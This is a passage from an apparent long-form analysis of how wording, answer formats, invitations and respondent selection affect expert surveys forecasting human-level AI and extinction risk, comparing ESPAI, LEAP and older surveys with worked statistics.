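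The 34-year figure for HLMI depends little on curve fitting. In the fixed-years format, respondents' average probability was 35% at 20 years and 55% at 40 years, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% at about 35 years.

Two regressions estimate the effect while controlling for differences in who received each format. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that timelines were 57% shorter in the fixed-probabilities format. By that estimate, someone who would say 40 years in the other format would say about 17 in this one. When their model included both personal characteristics and survey features, the answer format was the only factor with a statistically significant effect.

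The estimate from 2016 is smaller and less certain. Grace and colleagues regressed the logarithm of each person's median forecast on the same kinds of factors, and the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34. Since *e*^(−0.34) is about 0.71, timelines were about 29% shorter with that format. The standard error was 0.17, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% shorter to 49% shorter. This would be weak evidence on its own, but the later surveys found an effect in the same direction, and AI Impacts had seen the same pattern when it tested its questions on online workers.

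The effect is less regular for specific tasks. Levermore (2023), who checked the 2016 forecasts against what had happened since, compared the two formats on ten tasks that had median answers for a ten-year date in both. The fixed-years forecast was later for five tasks, the same for three and earlier for two. Between 24 and 52 people answered each task question, split across the two formats, so some reversals would be likely by chance. Still, the pattern is less consistent than AI Impacts suggested.

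The gap between tasks and occupations appears in both formats. In the fixed-probabilities format of 2023, the median time until a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation of labor. In the fixed-years format, the median probability within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation of labor.

### Why the formats might disagree

Nobody has established the cause. Respondents may treat the supplied numbers as a hint about the timescale. A list of 10, 20 and 40 years makes 10 years look like the near future, so a respondent may give it a low probability and work upwards. Someone asked when there will be a "small chance" of 10% gets no such hint, and may answer with a small number of years because the chance is small.

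The fixed-probabilities format also assumes that the event will eventually become 90% likely. A researcher who sees a 25% chance that HLMI never arrives cannot truthfully give a year for 90%. They can write "never", leave the answer blank, or name a year anyway. The fixed-years format doesn't cause this problem, because the researcher can give any probability up to 75% for any date. This difference could explain some of the gap at 90%, but it is a poor explanation for the gap at 10%, where such a researcher could still name a year.

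AI Impacts could test the first explanation by varying the years it supplies, but it has never deliberately done so. In the 2016 survey, it accidentally asked about HLMI within 40 years instead of the 50 it used for the other events, and it kept the 40 so that later rounds would be comparable. This accident can't replace an experiment because everyone in the fixed-years group got the same 40 years.

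A proper test would ask some respondents about 10, 20 and 40 years and others about 20, 50 and 100, then compare the two groups' probabilities for 20 years. If the hint matters, 20 years should get a lower probability when it is the first date on the list. Detecting a doubling of the forecast date would take about 50 people per version, based on the sample-size formula from the name experiment and again assuming a standard deviation of 1.2, and a round of ESPAI would have more than enough respondents.

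### Averaging the two formats

ESPAI has weighted the two formats equally in its headline forecasts since the first survey in 2016. In their paper on that survey, Grace and colleagues explained that earlier forecasting research had documented differences between the formats but had not clearly established which was more accurate, so they averaged them.

The averaging is easy to reproduce roughly with two constant-chance curves. In the fixed-years curve, the probability that HLMI has *not* arrived halves every 34 years. In the fixed-probabilities curve, it halves every 17 years. If *x* is the first probability at some date, the second is *x*², because it has halved twice as many times. The average reaches 50% when

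(*x* + *x*²) / 2 = 1/2

which gives *x* ≈ 0.618 and a date about 24 years away. This matches the published combined forecast of 2047. If the fixed-probabilities format got three-quarters of the weight instead of half, the date would be about 20 years away, or 2043. With three-quarters of the weight on the fixed-years format, it would be about 28 years away, or 2051. So the choice of equal weights matters by a few years either way, which is less than the gap between the formats might suggest.

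Equal weighting works best if the two formats err in opposite directions by similar amounts. If one format is accurate and the other is biased, the average includes some of the bias. If both formats make people's answers too late, the average will be too late as well. AI Impacts has no evidence that the errors cancel out.

Adamczewski defends combining the answers about tasks and occupations by comparing it to the practice of merging the two answer formats. He argues that people who object to merging different versions of a question should also object to merging the formats. But the two formats definitely ask about the same event, so their average is at least an estimate of a single belief.

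The average is more reliable for comparing one round with another. Each round of ESPAI splits its respondents between the formats in the same way, so a constant bias in either format should largely cancel out. The HLMI forecast also fell too much between 2022 and 2023 for format to explain the change. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts, at 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

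### Which format is more accurate?

A standard way to compare forecasts with outcomes is the Brier score. For each forecast, it takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares:

*B* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

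In early 2023, Levermore used this method on the 32 task forecasts from the 2016 survey. Levermore counted ten tasks that had become feasible, close to the nine or so that the experts' median answers implied, and the forecasts scored 0.21. Making all the forecasts later by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score by at least 0.05, and making them all earlier by the same factor worsened it by 0.08.

This was a decent result for the fixed-probabilities format, but it did not compare the two formats. Levermore left out the fixed-years answers because the earliest date they covered was ten years after the survey, and only about six and a half years had passed. The test with later dates is a rough substitute for them, and it suggests that later forecasts would have done worse. However, the test was somewhat unfair to later dates. If experts gave a task a 10% chance by year 5 and a 50% chance by year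 10, Levermore counted this as 10% for any date in between, which already made the forecasts look more cautious than they were. Moving the dates later then made them look even more cautious.

The respondents answered in May and June 2016, so the ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026 and both formats can now be scored on the same date. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median answer for a 50% chance in the fixed-probabilities format was exactly ten years. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so for these tasks the comparison between formats depends entirely on the fixed-years forecasts.

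One of the 15 tasks was composing a song good enough for the American Top 40. Respondents in the fixed-years format gave it a 27.5% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. This forecast scores about 0.53 if the task was feasible by the deadline and about 0.08 if it was not. Across a group of tasks with the same pair of forecasts from the two formats, the fixed-years format would score better if fewer than about 39% of the tasks became feasible in time.

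By February 2023, Levermore had already judged 6 of the 15 tasks feasible, or 40%, and later progress can only have raised that number. If 27.5% were typical of the fixed-years answers, the fixed-probabilities format would be more accurate. It may not be typical, since Levermore's sample of ten tasks included several where the formats agreed or where the fixed-years forecast was earlier. A full comparison, which nobody appears to have published, would need the fixed-years median for every task and a judgment of which were feasible in mid-2026.

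A more dramatic miss in the 2023 survey is the forecast of 27 years for AI to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, about three years after the survey, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). He published it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The full wording of the question asks for a machine that solves such a problem "without more input from humans", and Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).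 A strict judge might therefore not count this proof, but 27 years now looks far too long.

This example can't show that the format with earlier dates is better, because the 27 years is an average over both formats. An analyst could separate them using the published answers, but a single early arrival would favor whichever group happened to expect the event sooner. There is also a selection problem, because three years after a survey people can see which milestones arrived early but not which will arrive late. A fair test has to score all the tasks on one date, including those that machines still can't do.

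In the 2023 survey, the earliest date fixed-years respondents were asked about was October 2033. Analysts could estimate earlier probabilities from the fitted curves, but they would then be testing the shape of the curve as well as the respondents' judgment. Even if one format proved clearly more accurate on tasks, it might not be the better format for HLMI. Levermore cautions that accuracy on nearer questions may be weak evidence of accuracy on distant ones.

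### Percentages and odds

The largest recorded effect of answer format comes from a question about human extinction. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, asked college graduates for the chance of extinction in two ways. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they saw examples of unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is about 750,000 times lower.

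Accounts of the experiment differ on what the graduates were estimating. Grace and colleagues describe it as a question about existential risks from AI. Yarrow (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, gives the two medians as estimates of human extinction by 2100, without mentioning a cause. On that description, the figures cover extinction from any cause, including pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, so it would be wrong to quote either as the public's estimate of the risk from AI.

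The experiment changed both the answer format and whether respondents saw example probabilities, and either change could have affected the forecasts. A percentage box encourages whole numbers from 0 to 100, and few people would think to type 0.0000067 into it, whereas "1 in X" makes very small chances easy to express. The examples included the chance of being killed by lightning, which the survey put at 1 in 300,000, and a respondent who thinks extinction is less likely than that will give a tiny number. To separate the two effects, researchers would need two more groups, one that answers in percentages after reading the examples and one that answers "1 in X" without them.

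This matters for ESPAI because respondents estimate the probability of extinction as a percentage, and the median answer to most versions of the question is 5%. If researchers write 5% when they mean something far smaller, the survey greatly exaggerates their concern. Grace considers this unlikely. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would choose 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is unclear what 10% or 50% would mean if 5% meant a probability near zero.

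These points count against the idea that respondents round up a tiny number they have in mind. They are weaker evidence against the idea that respondents have no number in mind and base their answer on the scale. Such respondents may pick 5% because it looks like a suitably low percentage, and might have picked 1 in 10,000 on a different scale.

Other evidence from Grace suggests that comparisons may not lower estimates. In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. If comparisons lowered estimates, the first group should have given lower answers, because people who have thought hard about the subject have presumably come across other small risks to compare it with. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, the first group may have thought about AI because they were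 concerned about it, so the difference doesn't show how comparisons would affect other people's estimates.

Grace also points out that, as far as she knows, the effect has been seen only once, and that even if it is real, the answers in odds may not be more reliable. A list that includes death by lightning may correct a careless answer, or it may lead people to treat extinction as the same sort of event. A second experiment with AI researchers would at least show whether their quantitative training protects them from the effect.

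This probably has little effect on forecasts of HLMI. Most of the probabilities in those questions are between 10% and 90%, where percentages and odds are about equally easy to use. Some people who answered 0% for the next ten years may have meant 0.1%, but that difference hardly changes the average.

### Asking experts what other experts will say

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the extinction experiment, had to correct its description of a result because of the form of the answer. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys specialists in AI and related fields. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030. Respondents were asked to predict what percentage of the panel would, at that time, say each scenario best matched the general level of AI progress.

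The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute at first presented these figures as the chance of each scenario. In November 2025, Yarrow objected on the EA Forum, a discussion site, that respondents had predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. An election forecast that gives a candidate 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

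An invented respondent shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an expert sees a 70% chance that AI will disappoint, in which case 10% of the panel will choose "rapid", and a 30% chance that it will surge ahead, in which case 60% will. Three different numbers could describe this expert's view of rapid progress:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Most likely share of the panel choosing "rapid" | 10% |
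| Average share, 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% | 25% |
| Chance that most of the panel chooses "rapid" | 30% |

The question is unclear about whether respondents should give the first number or the second, and the institute's original summary reads most naturally as the third. If the expert reports the average share, the answer is also a probability in one sense, because a randomly chosen panelist has a 25% chance of picking "rapid". But this holds only if respondents think in averages, and the probability is still about what a panelist will say.

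At least one panelist misread the answers as the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. The panelist admitted this in the discussion under Yarrow's post and concluded that the question was too confusing to be useful.

Connacher, who co-wrote the report, defended the design by arguing that nobody can settle objectively which of three loosely described scenarios has come true, but the institute can count votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them well. A commenter on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025) added that researchers often ask what other people will say because respondents can then be more candid than they would be about their own views. These are good reasons to ask about votes, but they don't justify reporting the answers as something else. By early December 2025 the institute had changed the wording and kept the same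 numbers. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match.

The correction did not resolve Yarrow's first complaint, which was about the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can make a song as good as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents could not choose a scenario with less progress. Yarrow argued that people use a list like this to judge which outcomes are reasonable, which pulls their answers towards faster progress.

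Connacher replied that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, that respondents could understand this, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, noted that respondents expected only 28% of the panel to choose "slow", which suggests that most of them did not think the slow scenario set the minimum unreasonably high.

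The list of options could have produced that 28%, which undermines Tereick's argument. If the scenarios led respondents to expect more progress, they would expect few people to choose the slowest one. Yarrow made a similar point, adding that a very high figure for "slow" could just as easily have been taken as proof that respondents had seen past the wording. Answers to a single version of a question can't show whether its wording biased them. Tereick also suggested checking the answers against other LEAP questions that allow for very little progress. This is a better test, though Yarrow found those questions hard to match with the scenarios.

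A direct test would give a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves between 2025 and 2030. Some votes would move from "slow" to the new option even if the list had no influence, because the new option would better match some outcomes. The share for "rapid" is more informative, because a respondent who expects 23% of the panel to choose it has no reason to lower that figure when an option is added at the other end of the scale. If the figure fell anyway, the original list had been biasing answers towards faster progress. Connacher said that the institute was running tests of this general kind within LEAP and would publish the results.

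## Priming by invitations, assumptions and earlier questions

A survey's invitation can prime respondents before the first question by hinting at the topic and at who is behind the survey. These hints can also affect who replies. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from ESPAI, and much of it concerns the questions about human extinction.

### Keeping the topic out of the invitation

AI Impacts told the people it invited in 2023 that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". It did not mention risk, because doing so might have attracted researchers who worry about AI and put off those who dismiss the worry. AI Impacts used similarly bland wording on the opening page of the previous round, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), describing a study of progress in artificial intelligence and asking for "current best guesses".

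The 2023 emails still contained some clues, since they named some of the survey team and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds. Grace doubts that these links gave much away, because the linked pages do not put extinction first. But the second item in the summary on the 2022 results page is the median probability of an outcome such as human extinction, so anyone who followed that link and read a few lines would have seen it.

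A researcher might also recognize the organizations. In 2022 Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations, using combinations of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and AI Impacts, or no institution. All the combinations of logos got response rates of 8–9%, before reminders raised the overall rate to about 17%. Response rates varied more with the stated affiliations. They were especially high for "Oxford" alone and especially low for "Oxford" with the Future of Humanity Institute, but Grace saw no pattern beyond noise.

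We would expect that last contrast if Bostrom's institute put people off, but it is very weak evidence because Grace was trying to raise the response rate, not run an experiment. She sent small, successive batches, changed other parts of the email at the same time, and concentrated on whatever seemed to be working. Reliably distinguishing an 8% response rate from a 9% one takes about 12,000 invitations per version, and the whole 2022 survey went to about 4,300 people. Even distinguishing 8% from 12% takes nearly 900 invitations per version.

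A larger test of the same kind would still miss part of the problem. If a logo attracted 20 worried researchers and drove away 20 unworried ones, the response rate would stay the same but the answers would change. To detect this, the survey team would have to compare the forecasts of people who saw different logos.

### What a response rate says about bias

In 2023, 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses responded, or 15%. AI Impacts announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and paid respondents $50 for about 16 minutes' work. It first tested the payment by offering it to a random 5% of its list and offering nothing to another 5%. Grace and colleagues report that the group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered it to everyone.

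In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) ran a survey described in *Visions, values, voices* (2025) and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). It received more than 4,000 responses, and the team believes it is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Grace puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4% and argues that ESPAI's 15% is a point in ESPAI's favor. Grace runs ESPAI, but the general argument is reasonable, since people who answer without much prompting may be unusually interested in the subject.

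The response rate is only half of what determines the bias, however. If a share *r* of the people invited respond, their average answer is *a*, and the average among everyone else would have been *b*, then

bias = (1 − *r*) × (*a* − *b*)

The first factor differs little between a response rate of 15% (0.85) and one of 4% (0.96). The second factor could have any value, and we cannot infer it from the response rate.

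In the 2023 ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that the long-run impact of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This would be a minority view among everyone invited only if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents held it. If only 4% had responded, that threshold would be just under 50%. In either case, the view would lose its majority if it were eight or nine percentage points less common among non-respondents than among respondents.

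To see how respondents differed from non-respondents, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

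These differences in response rate matter only if the groups also give different answers, and mostly their answers are similar. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question. If they were 84% as likely to respond, their share should have been about 46%. Correcting for this would make the forecast less than a year earlier.

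The citation figure supports a guess by Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, that junior people would be more likely to reply. She made it in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, where she said that she had ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. Junior people's higher response rate made little difference to the extinction figures. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 5%, almost the same share as in the full sample. The share was somewhat lower, 48%, among respondents with 20 or more years in their field.

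Public records can't show whether people skipped the survey because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining why they had declined. Twelve people used it, and two said they had declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research: advocacy for slowing AI down, and attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Such refusals would tend to leave the sample more worried about long-term risks than the field as a whole, but two responses are too few to show how large the effect is.

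The evidence is better for people who opened the survey. Of the 3,270 who did so in 2023, 492 left without answering anything. If all 492 left because they considered the extinction talk absurd and would have answered below 5%, adding them would lower the share at 5% or above from 58% to 49%, and the median to just below 5%. The true effect must be much smaller, since people close surveys for many reasons and only the third page mentioned extinction.

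After that, 95% of those who answered anything finished the survey. Only 73% finished in the 2022 round, so Grace's argument that hardly anyone left in disgust is weaker for that year.

In the 2023 survey, 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace uses this as a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. Even if all of them gave at least 5%, 53% of the other respondents would have done so too. The majority therefore does not depend on this group, but it could still depend on a modest difference between respondents and the people who never opened the email, which nobody has measured. Grace suggests offering some people much more than $50 and checking whether the extra respondents give different answers.

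In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam of the UCL team writes that the team's survey suggests researchers are not concerned. The contrast with ESPAI could come from different questions as well as different respondents. A respondent can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. In ESPAI, 86% of those asked said that AI-driven false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

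### Being told to suppose that HLMI will exist

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them, as Hubert Dreyfus had declined to answer Müller and Bostrom's. Dietterich told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every AI researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could be used to support alarming conclusions.

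The question about long-run impact is the clearest case. It asks respondents to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and then divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. It was also the only question in the survey that people could not skip, so a researcher who thought HLMI impossible had to answer under that assumption or leave the survey.

A careful respondent can assume for the sake of argument that HLMI will exist without believing it will, but the answer becomes misleading when people report it without the assumption. Suppose a researcher sees a 60% chance that HLMI will ever exist and a 5% chance that, if it does, the result will be extremely bad. The chance of a disaster caused by HLMI is then 60% × 5%, or 3%. Anyone who quotes this researcher's 5% as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity has dropped the assumption and overstated the risk. Dietterich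 is right on this point, regardless of what any survey finds.

His broader suspicion, that the assumption pushes people towards alarming answers, can be checked. AI Impacts also asked about extinction without telling respondents to assume HLMI. If the assumption raised the estimates, they should be lower without it. They were higher:

| Question in 2023 | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
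| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, three versions without the assumption | 5%, 10% and 5% | 14–19% | 41–51% |

This counts against Dietterich's suspicion, but it is not a clean test. Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes in the first question but enter a single number in the others. Everyone had also answered the first question before reaching the others at the end of the survey, so they had already been told to imagine a world with HLMI. To isolate the effect of the assumption, AI Impacts would have to put the extinction question first for a random half of respondents.

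The five outcomes also cast doubt on the claim that any result would have been alarming. Respondents gave "extremely good" a median probability of 10% and "extremely bad" 5%, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

Dietterich's complaint about perspective extends beyond the one assumption. Grace replies that a random half of respondents rated a list of other concerns, including misinformation, inequality and authoritarian rule, before anything mentioned extinction. This shows that the survey covers concerns other than extinction. The random split could also serve as a priming experiment, because the other half answered the impact question without seeing the list. An analyst could use the published answers to compare the two halves' estimates for extremely bad outcomes.

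Grace's main evidence that concerned researchers do not drive the result is that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The survey gave "I can't remember thinking about this" as an example of "very little". These respondents are unlikely to have joined because they fear extinction, so the result is a good answer to the charge that the survey attracted too many worried researchers.

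It is a poor answer to Dietterich. Someone who has never thought about a subject has little to go on except the question, and is probably more open to suggestion than someone with a settled view. If a survey raises extinction in a serious tone, such a person may feel that 0% would be rash and write 5%. The group that best rules out bias in who took part is therefore the one in which priming would be hardest to rule out. (A quarter of respondents in 2022 did answer 0% for an extremely bad outcome, so the tone did not stop everyone.)

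The machine learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in the survey and later regretted doing so. He objected that it encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how or when this would happen, or what the AI could do. He also thought that such vague ideas distracted from more urgent problems.

Grace told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Elsewhere she adds that people used to claim nobody in the field was worried, which even rough guesses can disprove, and that policymakers act on guesses about the future whether or not they write them down. These are good reasons to ask the question, but the answers are still vague, which Grace lists among the survey's limitations. Some respondents commented that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind.

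### Three ways to ask about extinction

AI Impacts added direct questions about extinction in 2022. Grace (2022) explained that "extremely bad" had come to seem ambiguous. In 2023 each respondent got one of three versions at random. All three ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and they differ in the cause and the deadline:

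| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The third version addresses part of van Erven's objection by setting a deadline. The mean is only 1.8 percentage points lower with the deadline than without it, about 1.7 times the standard error, so chance could explain the gap. Consistent respondents who expect HLMI within a few decades should also give only slightly lower estimates with the deadline, because most of the danger they foresee would fall within the century.

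The second version is more puzzling because respondents gave it a higher probability than the first. If people lose control of an advanced AI system and this causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction. The first version includes that case along with others, such as a war fought with AI-designed weapons, so its probability should be at least as high.

In 2022, when the medians were also 5% and 10%, AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be noise. Only 149 and 162 people had answered the two versions. The medians also exaggerate the gap, because people like round numbers and few answers lie between 5% and 10%. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the first version gave at least 10%, compared with 51% for the second. The medians were 5% and 10% because those shares fall on either side of 50%.

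But chance no longer seems to be the whole explanation. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The difference was in the same direction in both years. It is also larger among the more worried respondents, since the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points in the first version and 29 in the second.

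The other explanation from AI Impacts is the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. "The bridge will collapse because nobody has replaced the rusted bolts" can seem more likely than "The bridge will collapse" because it tells a story, even though it describes only one way for the bridge to fall. Losing control of AI is also a familiar story, and it fits this outcome unusually well because people who cannot control a powerful machine are already partly disempowered.

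Respondents may also have read the second version differently. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" can sound like a given, leaving them to estimate only its consequences. Someone who sees a 30% chance of losing control, and a 30% chance that this would lead to extinction, should answer 9%. If they take the loss of control as given, they will answer 30%. In that case the gap is a definition effect. This resembles Dietterich's complaint, except that a noun phrase implies the assumption instead of an instruction stating it.

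AI Impacts could separate the two explanations by asking, "What is the probability that humans will lose control of advanced AI systems and that this will cause human extinction?", with the same clause about disempowerment. This wording keeps the story but makes it clear that the loss of control is uncertain. If the mean stayed near 19%, the story would be the more likely cause. If it fell below 16%, respondents had probably been assuming that humans would lose control.

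### An added example that changed nothing

One change of wording in 2023 had no detectable effect. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, which it defined as research aimed mainly at minimizing the potential risks of AI systems. Half of the respondents saw four examples of such research, such as making algorithms easier to interpret and studying long-term existential risks. The other half also saw a fifth, finding and reducing biases in AI models.

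The fifth example had no clear effect. Among 1,329 respondents, the two groups' average answers differed by only 3% of a standard deviation. Grace and colleagues give a *p*-value of 0.564, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. An effect was plausible because some researchers regard "AI safety" as a preoccupation with remote dangers and care more about unfair decisions by existing systems. Telling them that work on bias counts could have made them more favorable.

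The sample was large enough for the high *p*-value to be informative. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends to about 14% of a standard deviation in one direction and 8% in the other, so a large effect is very unlikely. The example could still have changed the minds of a small group without moving the average much.

### Why some changes matter more than others

Dividing each difference by the spread of the answers puts the effects of different wordings on a common scale:

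| Change in the 2023 survey | Answers | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Every occupation instead of every task, with questions about jobs first | 93 years instead of 24 | about 1.1 |
| Survey supplies years instead of probabilities | 34 years instead of 17 | about 0.6 |
| Extinction through inability to control AI instead of through AI advances | mean of 19.4% instead of 16.2% | 0.13 |
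| Deadline of 100 years for extinction | mean of 14.4% instead of 16.2% | 0.08 |
| Extra example of safety research | no detectable change | 0.03 |

The first two figures are rough because they use the assumed standard deviation of 1.2 for the logarithm of the years. With a standard deviation of 2, they would be about 0.7 and 0.35, still well above the rest.

The answer scale may account for some of this. A number of years has no upper limit, and a respondent without a firm view could reasonably write 15 or 150. A question about priorities with five options, from "much less" to "much more", allows less variation. Most researchers also have some opinion on whether safety deserves more attention, and can report it without calculating anything. The extinction questions fall in between, since the scale stops at 100% and most answers are near the bottom. But answers can still be unstable on a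 limited scale, as Karger and colleagues' experiment showed when it found a very large gap between answers given as percentages and answers given as odds.

The changes also differ in how much they give respondents to base an answer on. A list of dates suggests a timescale, and picturing the last job to be automated supplies a reason for a late answer, but a fifth example of safety research adds little to a definition that already covers it. The largest effect comes from the comparison that changed the most things at once, so it may combine several moderate effects.

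AI Impacts could test whether the open answer scale or the content of the wording matters more by adding an example that the definition of HLMI already covers, such as "including every task in a surgeon's work". If the forecast still moved by years, answers on an open scale would be sensitive even to redundant wording. If the forecast did not change, the large effects probably depend on what the new wording brings to mind.

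## Comparing surveys that used different terms

Wording effects do the most harm when someone compares two surveys to see whether opinion has changed. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists on how long it would take to build computers with "intelligence at adult human level". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how the institute's expert panel, LEAP, answered a question about "artificial general intelligence" that spring. In the half century between the two, survey teams changed the term, its definition, the respondents and how they calculated the results, usually several at once.

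### Fifty years of questions

The table below lists the main surveys by the year in which people answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP began in 2025 with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The AI Digest survey collected forecasts from 421 volunteers around the start of 2025, mostly people who followed the AI Digest on X or read its newsletter. The research group Epoch AI helped to analyze the answers.

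| Asked in | Term | What machines must do | Respondents | Answer format; summary | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Michie | none | show "intelligence at adult human level" | 67 computer scientists | choice of five time spans | none |
| 2006, AI@50 conference | none | simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence" | 123 attendees | choice of five time spans | none; 100 of 123 chose over 50 years or never |
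| 2009, AGI conference | human-level AI | pass a third-grade exam; pass the Turing test; do Nobel-quality science | 21 attendees | fixed probabilities; median | 2030; 2040; 2045 |
| 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom | human-level machine intelligence | "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks" | 35 conference attendees | fixed probabilities; median | 2050 |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | HLMI | "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 170 responses from four groups | fixed probabilities; median | 2040 |
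| 2016, ESPAI | HLMI | "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 352 machine learning authors | both formats; average of curves | 2061 |
| 2017, Walsh | HLMI | as in Müller and Bostrom | 200 AI authors; 101 robotics experts | fixed probabilities, eight options; median | 2061; 2065 |
| 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | none | do 90% or 99% of paid human tasks as well as a typical human | 164 conference attendees | fixed probabilities; median | 2043; 2068 |
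| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | human-level machine intelligence | do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task" | 289 machine learning authors | both formats; median curve | 2060 |
| 2022, 2023 and 2024, ESPAI | HLMI | as in 2016 | authors at leading AI venues | both formats; average of curves | 2060; 2047; 2042 |
| 2025, AI Digest | HLMI | as in ESPAI | 421 volunteers | expected date; median | 2030 |
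| 2026, LEAP | AGI | beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job | expert panel | probability by 2100, then year if it happens; median | 2050, if before 2100 |

Michie's poll has no 50% year because he offered only broad time spans. Müller and Bostrom report his results as 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to 62, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages. Either way, about seven in ten answers were for 50 years or more.

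The dates bear little relation to how demanding the definitions are. They range from 2030 to 2061 under the ESPAI definition, and from 2040 to 2065 under Müller and Bostrom's easier one. Changes in opinion over time explain only part of that spread. The AI Digest gave its volunteers the ESPAI definition at about the time of ESPAI's December 2024 round, and their median was 2030, compared with 2042 in ESPAI. The volunteers were a distinctive group. Epoch AI reports that three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

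The figures for current opinion are 2042 from ESPAI and 2050 from LEAP. The older rows show past opinion. Machine learning authors gave the 2061 figure in 2016, so quoting it as their current view is a mistake.

### The panel's 2026 forecast

LEAP's definition of AGI requires that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

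The institute asked indirectly when such a system would exist. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that one does, and then for the year in which this will happen if it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

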